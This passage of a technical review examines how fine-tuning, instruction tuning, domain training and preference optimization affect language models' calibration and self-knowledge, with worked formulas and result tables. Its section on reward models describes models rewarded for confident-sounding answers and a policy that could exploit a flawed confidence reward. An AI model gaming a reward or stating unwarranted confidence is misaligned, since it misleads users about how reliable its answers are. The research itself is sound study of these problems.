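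When an example is unknown, the answer the model considers most likely is wrong. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of only 10%, the loss is 2.30, and training can reduce it only by moving probability away from the answers the model rated more likely. Training on unknown facts therefore penalizes confident mistakes, and confidence in the right answer grows only as the model learns it. Wang and colleagues explain this more loosely. They say known examples are close to what the model already predicts, so its confidence in them grows quickly, while unknown examples require the model to change how it separates the options.

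"Unknown" is a slightly misleading label in the multiple-choice experiments. A model that guessed among four options would be right in about 40 of its 160 sampled answers, so a model that is never right is consistently choosing a wrong option. The unknown OpenBookQA examples therefore mostly corrected firm mistakes, and those corrections may have improved calibration more than the new information did. This objection applies less to the medical experiment. Wang and colleagues had removed the answer options from those questions, so a model that lacked the fact was unlikely to guess it, and calibration still got worse as the share of known examples grew.

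### Restraining confidence on familiar examples

Deleting known examples from the training set didn't reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it when the model was trained on ARC-Challenge but worsened it when the model was trained on OpenBookQA.

Wang and colleagues instead kept all the examples and penalized high confidence only on the familiar ones. They call this method CogCalib. Collecting 170 answers per question would be far too slow during training, so CogCalib uses the loss itself as the test. If the loss on an example is below a threshold, the model probably knows the answer already. The training loss becomes

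$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p + I \cdot \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}},$$

where $I$ is 1 for a familiar example and 0 otherwise, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is the penalty on confidence, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. As the model learns, CogCalib regularly resets the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones on a small set of examples. This quick test classified about 99% of the multiple-choice examples correctly and 84% of the open-ended ones.

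One of the penalties they tried was *label smoothing*, an older technique from image recognition. Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the correct answer and 0% for everything else. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ options, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,q_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right]\log p_k,$$

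where $q_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With four options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 92.5% for the correct option and 2.5% for each of the rest. If the model divides the remaining probability equally, the loss is 0.50 when the correct option has 70%, 0.35 at 92.5%, and 0.44 at 99%. Pushing confidence from 92.5% to 99% now makes the loss worse. In a language model $K$ is the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, so the target for the correct token is just over 90%.

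Label smoothing is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model gets its best expected score by assigning it a probability of 65.5%. It builds in some underconfidence to offset the overconfidence that training would otherwise produce.

CogCalib with label smoothing as the penalty greatly reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error on every multiple-choice set and had little effect on accuracy. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and with *temperature scaling*, which adjusts the temperature after training to fit a sample of questions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

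| Training and test set | Accuracy: ordinary / CogCalib | ECE: ordinary | ECE: temperature scaling | ECE: CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% / 85.6% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% / 81.6% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande (small) | 78.0% / 80.1% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande (medium) | 84.5% / 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% / 90.2% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

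Across all seven tasks, including two open-ended ones, Llama3-8B's ECE was on average 57% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to every example instead of only the selected ones, or to an equal number chosen at random.

CogCalib also improved calibration on kinds of question the model had not been fine-tuned on, which temperature scaling did not always do. After training on the open-ended HotpotQA, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.127 on OpenBookQA. Applying the temperature that suited HotpotQA raised this to 0.407, while CogCalib with label smoothing lowered it to 0.054. Kadavath and colleagues' single temperature worked across questions that all had lettered options, whereas here a temperature suited to written phrases was applied to single-letter answers.

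Wang and colleagues evaluated CogCalib only on accuracy and ECE. Their results therefore show that training can prevent much of the overconfidence, but they don't show that CogCalib makes a model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Confidence in languages outside the training data

Fine-tuning can also raise confidence on material that the training examples don't cover. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the base models Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on instructions in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text). They then tested the models on two sets of translated MMLU-style questions, one in 42 languages and the other in 29.

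In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. In Amharic, Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 28.1% after training on the OpenHermes instruction set, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.071 to 0.187. The same model's ECE rose even more in English, from 0.032 to 0.311, but its English accuracy also improved, from 46.1% to 52.9%.

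Label smoothing improved calibration even though Huang and colleagues applied it only to the instruction data. Averaged over the 42 languages, it cut the ECE of the OpenHermes-trained Gemma2-2B from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.0%. It lowered average ECE for every combination of model and instruction set, but not in every language. For Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca, ECE in Amharic rose from 0.144 without smoothing to 0.204 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.321 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

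Instruction tuning didn't always harm calibration. On the 29-language set, Mistral-7B's expected calibration error fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after training on two of the three instruction sets, but rose to 0.197 after training on Alpaca.

Huang and colleagues didn't sort their examples into known and unknown, so their experiment can't show that familiar examples caused the overconfidence. But their results are consistent with that explanation. A model can lower its loss on familiar examples by making all its predictions sharper, which would affect its answers in Amharic as well as in English.

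Three of the same researchers had earlier proposed a different explanation in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025). They use a theorem that limits how large calibration error can become on unfamiliar data. The limit is looser when a model's internal features overlap more, and fine-tuning tends to increase that overlap. A looser limit allows the error to grow but doesn't mean that it will. They also found that label smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model more than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They think a small model with a large vocabulary has difficulty concentrating its probability on a few tokens, so it has less overconfidence to remove. Size can't be the only factor, since Gemma2-2B benefited so much in the multilingual tests.

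### New facts and forgotten ones

The finding that training on unknown facts improves calibration seems to contradict better-known research that found training on new facts makes models hallucinate more. In that research, a *hallucination* is a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on simple factual questions, such as where a place is located. They varied the share of Unknown examples in a training set of fixed size. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the unknown examples seriously reduced accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the best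 stopping point, but only 55.8% at the end.

The damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Gekhman and colleagues summarized it with a linear equation:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning a known example helped about as much as learning an unknown one hurt.

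In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) isolated the cause more clearly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and set aside other well-known facts for testing. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 12 points in the same test. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed near 96%.

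#### Bad habit or interference?

Training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge may cause this damage by teaching it to answer whether or not it knows. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because the harm spread to kinds of question that were absent from training. The alternative explanation is interference, in which new facts disturb the stored versions of similar old ones.

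Kaplan and colleagues tested the two explanations by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. Names that mixed real word fragments with codes caused intermediate losses. Every invented fact was equally unknown to the model, so a general habit of answering beyond its knowledge should have done similar harm with either kind of name. This is strong evidence that most of the damage was forgetting caused by interference.

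As a remedy, Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a frozen earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

#### How both findings can hold

A model can forget more facts and still be better calibrated, because calibration depends on the gap between accuracy and confidence. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with an average confidence of 95% after training on known facts, and 70 correctly with an average confidence of 72% after training on unknown facts. The model forgets more when trained on unknown facts, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 2 percentage points instead of 15.

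Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. tracked accuracy but not confidence, and Wang et al. didn't separately test facts the models had known before fine-tuning. These experiments therefore don't show whether a model becomes less confident in its answer when it forgets a fact. If it stays just as confident, forgetting itself will make calibration worse.

A much smaller experiment gives some reason to expect this. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model of 44 million parameters on invented biographies. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it became overconfident about people it had never encountered, though less confident than about familiar people. Fine-tuning it on new people quickly damaged what it knew about the old ones, but fine-tuning it on people it already knew did not.

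Findings on accuracy also conflict. Wang and colleagues found that deleting known examples improved accuracy, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples did not improve it and could reduce it. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this conflict. Learning where one town is doesn't help a model locate another, but learning to answer a difficult science question may help it answer others.

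The two lines of research have conflicting implications for developers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest filtering unknown facts out of the training data, and they note that the developers of Llama 3 matched their instruction-tuning examples to what the model already knew. Such filtering should protect existing knowledge, but the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that it will also inflate the model's confidence. Self-distillation might limit both the loss of knowledge and the overconfidence, since it keeps the model's probabilities close to their earlier values, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test its effect on calibration.

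Gekhman and colleagues also kept the unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". With half the training examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on relabelled examples correctly answered only about 36% of all the questions, so it must have declined some it could have answered. But if its answers were otherwise similar to those of the ordinary model, it would have got only about 16% of the declined questions right, so it had learned to recognise many of the questions it couldn't answer.

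## Fine-tuning for a task or a profession: translation, mathematics and medicine

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job, such as translating into one language or answering doctors' questions, and then interpret its confidence as before. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests whether this is safe by fine-tuning six models separately on each of three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The models are the small, older BART-Base and Flan-T5-Base, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

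They applied twelve confidence measures to every model and task, giving 216 combinations. Some measures use token probabilities. Others measure sampling consistency using *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. The researchers ran the model three times with different parts switched off and checked how far the outputs agreed. A few combine both approaches.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

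A translation can be partly right, so the researchers couldn't use AUROC, which only works when every answer is either right or wrong. For translation and SQuAD, they scored an answer's quality by its overlap with a reference answer, and for mathematics they used exact match. They calculated the *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR), which measures how well confidence ranks answers by quality.

To calculate it, one throws out answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If confidence is informative, the average climbs. PRR compares the area under this curve with two others, one for throwing out answers at random and one for an "oracle" that always throws out the worst remaining answer:

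$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Take four translations with quality scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The oracle's averages are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as it removes none, one, two and three of them, for a mean of 0.75. Random removal stays at 0.6 on average. Suppose the model's ranking swaps only the middle two. Its averages are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.725, so its PRR is 0.125/0.15, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0 and a reversed one −1.

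The paper calls this calibration. But PRR depends only on the order of the confidences, as AUROC does, so it measures discrimination.

### Gains and losses after fine-tuning

By the paper's count, fine-tuning worsened PRR in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 significantly) and improved it in 104 (47 significantly). This count is misleading because some of the measures rise with the model's confidence and others with its uncertainty. Entropy, for example, is high when the model is unsure and spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Fine-tuning BART on SQuAD raised the PRR of its average token probability by 0.63 and lowered the PRR of its entropy by 0.64. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the second counts as a loss.

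Seven of the twelve measures appear to run backwards in this way, so if all twelve got better at ranking a model's answers, the count would show five gains and seven losses. With the signs aligned, most or all of the measures improved in 12 of the 18 pairings of model and task and worsened in 5. In the remaining pairing, the results were mixed.

Four of the five declines were on GSM8K, and these are doubtful. Before training, each model's PRR on it had the same magnitude for every measure, as one would expect if the model got every problem wrong and there was nothing to rank. The researchers acknowledge that confidence may mean little before a model has learned the task, so they also compared the model after one *epoch* (one pass through the training data) with the finished model. By their count, 110 of the 216 combinations got worse over that period, but only two significantly.

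Smaller training choices, such as the number of epochs and examples, also mattered. PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained to translate, the measure that ranked its answers best in the early epochs was no longer the best in later ones. Increasing the number of training examples from 100 to as many as 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations. More examples also mean more training steps, but 13 significant differences remained when the researchers held the number of steps constant.

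### Why confidence drifts away from quality

The researchers also followed individual answers from the first epoch to the end of training. They called a change *relatively overconfident* if confidence rose while quality fell, and *relatively underconfident* if the reverse happened.

Average token probability tended toward overconfidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, 51% of the changes were relatively overconfident and 12% were relatively underconfident. With their signs aligned, all twelve measures also got worse at ranking Llama's SQuAD answers over the same period. Flan-T5 was the main exception to the trend toward overconfidence, with 80% of its translation changes relatively underconfident.

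The likely reason is the training loss, which can keep raising confidence after the answers have stopped improving, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. From one epoch to the next, BART's confidence rose on 63% of its mathematics answers, but quality rose with it on only 1.6%.

Consistency under dropout seemed to shift in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. In translation, 54% of BART's changes were relatively underconfident and only 6% relatively overconfident. One possible reason is that a model may learn to translate better while still varying its wording, since a sentence can have many good translations. This variation would lower a confidence score based on shared wording. But the measure is a variance, so a lower value means more agreement, and it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers reversed its sign before sorting the answers. If they didn't, many of the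 "underconfident" answers came from a model that had become both better and more consistent. The evidence for overconfidence in token probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence for underconfidence in consistency.

The ranking suffers when confidence rises more on some answers than on others for reasons unrelated to quality, whereas a uniform rise wouldn't harm it. To see how often this happened, the researchers looked at pairs of answers that confidence had ranked correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. When confidence was measured by average token probability, the usual cause in 10 of the 18 pairings of model and task was that the order of the confidences changed while the better answer stayed the better one. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and GSM8K, in most of these cases confidence had risen in the worse answer or fallen in the better one, without any change in that answer's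 quality.

One such influence may be similarity to the training data. A fine-tuned model gives high probability to text that resembles its training examples, and a wrong answer can resemble them as closely as a right one. The researchers measured how similar each test question was to its nearest training example, then calculated PRR with similarity in place of quality. For BART, token probability ranked the questions by similarity somewhat better than chance, with a PRR of 0.12 to 0.32 on GSM8K and about 0.10 to 0.21 on SQuAD. Flan-T5 showed a weaker effect on SQuAD and none on GSM8K, and neither model showed it in translation. Similarity to the training data explains only part of the drift, and the researchers tested it only in the two oldest models.

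### Picking out correct answers

The researchers fine-tuned the models on part of TruthfulQA and used confidence to pick out correct answers to the held-out questions. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases (six models with twelve measures each). This count has the same problem with signs, because a rise in AUROC can also mean a loss of information. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.69 to 0.55, while that of entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.46. Both moved toward 0.5, or chance, so both lost information. Average token probability is easier to interpret because it has a clear direction.

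| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The "before" scores were measured after one epoch for BART and Gemma-2-2B, and before any fine-tuning for the other models. Llama and Flan-T5 started with almost the same score but moved in opposite directions, so the starting score did not reliably predict the effect of training. The held-back questions were only part of an 817-question set, and chance could explain the smaller changes. Still, Qwen's confidence lost most of its usefulness for flagging doubtful answers.

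### A medical model and its general counterpart

Overconfidence matters more in medicine than in most fields, and medicine has many specialist models to test. The cleanest comparison is between a specialist model and the general model it came from. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text.

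The comparison used two tasks built from patients' health records. In the first, the model had to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the model had to say whether a word in a record was specialist jargon or ordinary language. The general model got 58.8% right and the medical one 53.1%, where random guessing would get 50%.

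UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks, while the general model stayed closer to perfect calibration. In the jargon task, UltraMedical was wrong and the general model right on 368 items. In 367 of these, UltraMedical had called an ordinary word jargon. On the items where only one model was right, the average gap between the raw scores (*logits*) for the two options was 3.04 for UltraMedical and 1.64 for the general model. With two options, a gap of $m$ corresponds to a probability of

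$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

so these gaps amount to about 95% and 84% confidence. Medical training seems to have taught the model that words in clinical notes are jargon, and to be sure of it.

Keng and Sun then split each model's output into contributions from its internal components. The most accurate components were largely the same in both models, but UltraMedical put more weight on a few that favoured the answer "jargon". When they adjusted only the weights on the components, UltraMedical matched the general model's accuracy. This suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the model used its knowledge more than the knowledge itself, which fits the view that some failures of self-knowledge are failures of readout. However, the adjustment used training examples from the same tasks, and Keng and Sun report its effect on accuracy, so it doesn't show that confidence also recovered.

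UltraMedical's loss of accuracy isn't typical of newer medical models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, compared 61 models on a large set of medical benchmarks and found that medical fine-tuning usually helped. For example, MedGemma-27B had an average win rate of 0.502 against other models, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it came from. These scores don't measure whether MedGemma is also better at judging its own answers.

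### Comparisons across model families

Other medical comparisons are harder to interpret because the medical model was not fine-tuned from the general model it is compared with. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for its confidence on 1,179 questions about medical images from three datasets. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, had an average ECE of 44%, against 28% for the general model Molmo-7B. Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may have harmed calibration.

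Their other two models weaken this explanation.

| Model | Type | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.3% | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.7% | 0.56 |
| Molmo-7B | General | 27.7% | 0.52 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.6% | 0.50 |

MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest calibration error of the four. LLaVA-NeXT is a fairer comparison for LLaVA-Med than Molmo is, because LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-Med both use the Mistral-7B language model. The gap between them is 12 points, compared with 17 between LLaVA-Med and Molmo. They still differ in more than medical training, because LLaVA-NeXT is an upgrade of the earlier LLaVA-1.5 design. Differences in accuracy could also explain much of the gap.

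The AUROC scores are more worrying than the differences in ECE. For both medical models, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the general models did only slightly better.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, found that two medical models, MeLLaMA-13B and Meditron-7B, were better calibrated than general models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. The models had to judge statements of "one-hop" medical facts as true or false. These facts are single links between two concepts, such as whether a drug is unsafe for patients with a given condition. Above 50%, MeLLaMA's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Li and colleagues call Meditron's calibration "far from satisfactory" because the model was overconfident across the middle of the range.

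They judged calibration from plotted curves and did not report ECE, and again the models came from different families. The medical models were also much more accurate, scoring 82% and 83% against an average of 68% for the Llama 3 models. Three quarters of the statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 75%, higher than any family of small general models. The medical models may therefore be better calibrated because they know the facts. If so, domain training could improve calibration where it fills a gap in knowledge, which would agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on unknown facts helps and training on familiar ones hurts. Nobody has tested this with medical models matched to their general counterparts.

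### Medical questions that have no answer

A medical model should also notice when a question can't be answered. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) built the MetaMedQA benchmark to test this, and argued in the title of their article that language models "lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning". The benchmark has 1,373 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For 115 of them the correct choice is "None of the above", and for 162, including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist, it is "I don't know or cannot answer".

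*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested two general-purpose systems on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 82.7% of all the questions correctly but chose "I don't know" on only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones, where it was the right choice. Jev assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options instead of writing text, and its developer trained it specifically to make those probabilities match how often it is right. Its calibration was much better than GPT-6 Sol's (an ECE of 0.063 against 0.146), and its discrimination was also better, though by less (an AUROC of 0.845 against 0.801). Yet it chose "I don't know" on only 10.5% of the unanswerable questions. For the invented organ, it picked an ordinary medical answer 52 times in 100.

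The prompt makes a large difference. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho note that GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with Griot and colleagues' basic prompt, but 44% to 52% when the prompt warned that such questions might appear. The model could evidently spot many of these questions but didn't do so by default. A warning might also make a model decline more questions it could have answered, which would offset some of the improvement.

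*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues against treating metacognition as a single ability that a model has or lacks. It compares two OpenAI models on MetaMedQA, asking each for an answer, a confidence score and a judgement of whether it needed more information.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
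| Recognised "None of the above" | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised "I don't know" | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The more capable model did better on every measure, which somewhat supports the view that self-knowledge grows with capability. Part of the rise in AUROC may reflect higher accuracy. GPT-5.5 still missed almost half of the unanswerable questions, even though its confidence was well calibrated overall. The question about missing information may have prompted both models to consider abstaining, which could explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better here than GPT-6 Sol without any hint.

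*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested whether GPT models could distinguish probable Alzheimer-type disease from cognitive problems caused by depression. The models' confidence carried some information about whether they were right, but newer or nominally stronger models were not necessarily better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

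### Testing again after training

This evidence doesn't support a general rule that domain training makes a model either overconfident or better at judging itself. UltraMedical, the only medical model here with a matched comparison, became more overconfident. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the effect differed between models trained on the same questions. Until someone can predict the direction of the effect, developers have to measure confidence again after fine-tuning.

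The new test should use the kind of question the model will face at work, because calibration can vary by subject. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration, as Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

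Discrimination can vary just as much within medicine. Jev's AUROC was 0.845 on the exam questions of MetaMedQA but 0.645 on difficult diagnostic cases. When it assigned a diagnosis a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong about one time in four.

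## Preference training and reward models that favour confident answers

Fine-tuning for a task can raise or lower a model's confidence. Preference optimization more often raises it, and researchers have found two reasons. Reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher, and the training objective turns small differences in score into large differences in probability.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, so asking a model how sure it was looked like a way around the problem. But *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that preference training can distort stated confidence too.

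### One answer, two confidence scores

Leng and colleagues tested whether stated confidence alone raises a reward model's score. They used RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better ("chosen") reply to each question with a worse ("rejected") one. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and attached a random score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence, so the score carried no information about the reply's quality.

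Researchers gave reward models two copies of the same reply, one with a high confidence number and one with a low number. A good reward model would score the high-confidence copy higher for a chosen reply and the low-confidence copy higher for a rejected one. The reward models tested scored the high-confidence copy higher in both cases. When the chosen reply had the low number and the rejected reply had the high one, the reward models scored the rejected reply higher much more often than they did without any numbers.

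The bias also appeared in a model trained with DPO, which can itself serve as a reward model. Its reward for a reply is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability it gives to reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. The bias varied in strength between reward models, and it was weaker when Leng and colleagues left out the instruction that asked for a confidence score.

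They also compared Llama3-8B before and after PPO, and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Before this preference training, both models' stated confidence varied fairly widely. Afterwards, most of their scores were at the top of the scale.

#### Where the bias comes from

Reward models learn from human ratings, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces their preference for confident answers to the raters. People mark down replies that express uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A reward model that predicts such ratings accurately will reproduce both faults.

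Newer reward models still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a major leaderboard, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

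Fein and colleagues could remove much of this bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted the part of each internal state $\mathbf{h}$ that lay along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The corrected reward models scored the direct version higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where they had ranked them wrongly. This suggests that the reward models already had some information about their own mistakes, which the general penalty for hedging had hidden. A similar correction for confidence labels (low, medium or high) helped some reward models but, at full strength, harmed the two that were initially best calibrated. Fein and colleagues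 didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on its confidence is unknown.

### Teaching the reward to value accurate confidence

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO. The first, *PPO-M*, retrains the reward model on replies with random confidence scores attached. Let $R(c,h)$ and $R(c,l)$ be its scores for a chosen reply with high and low confidence, and $R(r,h)$ and $R(r,l)$ the same for a rejected reply. The loss for each pair of replies is

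$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(c,h)-R(c,l)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(R(r,l)-R(r,h)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss falls as the reward model learns to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO then proceeds as usual with the retrained reward model.

The second method, *PPO-C*, keeps the original reward model and adjusts its scores during training. It first removes the stated confidence from the reply and scores what is left, which gives $\hat r$. It also keeps a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The final reward is

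$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w$ is 2. Suppose the average is 1.0 and a reply scores 1.5. With a stated confidence of 0.9 its reward rises to 1.9, and with 0.1 it drops to 1.1. For a reply that scores only 0.5, high confidence gives 0.1 and low confidence gives 0.9.

PPO-C's reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so it is highest at full confidence when a reply's expected score is even slightly above average, and at zero confidence otherwise. It also treats any reply that scores above average as correct. If PPO-C makes a model's confidence better calibrated, this is partly because training stops before the model has fully exploited the reward.

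### Did the repairs improve self-knowledge?

Both methods include the request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, whereas ordinary PPO never includes it. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward, Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with these prompts and the uncorrected reward model. The table shows the results when Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge without reasoning first.

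| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

The run with confidence prompts is the best evidence that biased rewards cause overconfidence. Its ECE almost equals its share of wrong answers, so the model must have claimed nearly full confidence on almost every question. Its AUROC for direct answers was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets, at or near chance. PPO-M used the same prompts and differed only in its reward model, yet its ECE was much lower and its AUROC was higher on five of the six sets. Mistral-7B showed no such clear drop in AUROC from the confidence prompts, possibly because its PPO run used a fifth of the learning rate.

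Ordinary PPO lowered Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) compared with SFT in 9 of 12 tests (six question sets, with and without reasoning), although Leng and colleagues write in their summary that PPO worsened calibration. Accuracy usually rose in these tests, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and the model's high confidence. Their summary fits Mistral-7B better, since its ECE rose slightly in most tests.

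PPO-M's headline result is on GSM8K. When Llama3-8B reasoned before answering, PPO-M lowered its ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, from 74.3% under PPO with confidence prompts to 77.0%. Without reasoning, the model got only about one problem in nine right, and neither PPO-M nor PPO-C corrected its confidence. Its ECE was 0.88 after ordinary PPO, 0.84 after PPO-M and 0.80 after PPO-C.

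Compared with ordinary PPO, the repaired versions (PPO-M and PPO-C) mostly lowered confidence across all answers. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE by almost three quarters, but AUROC stayed at 0.58. On TruthfulQA, the PPO model strongly favoured a confidence of 10, while PPO-M favoured 9.

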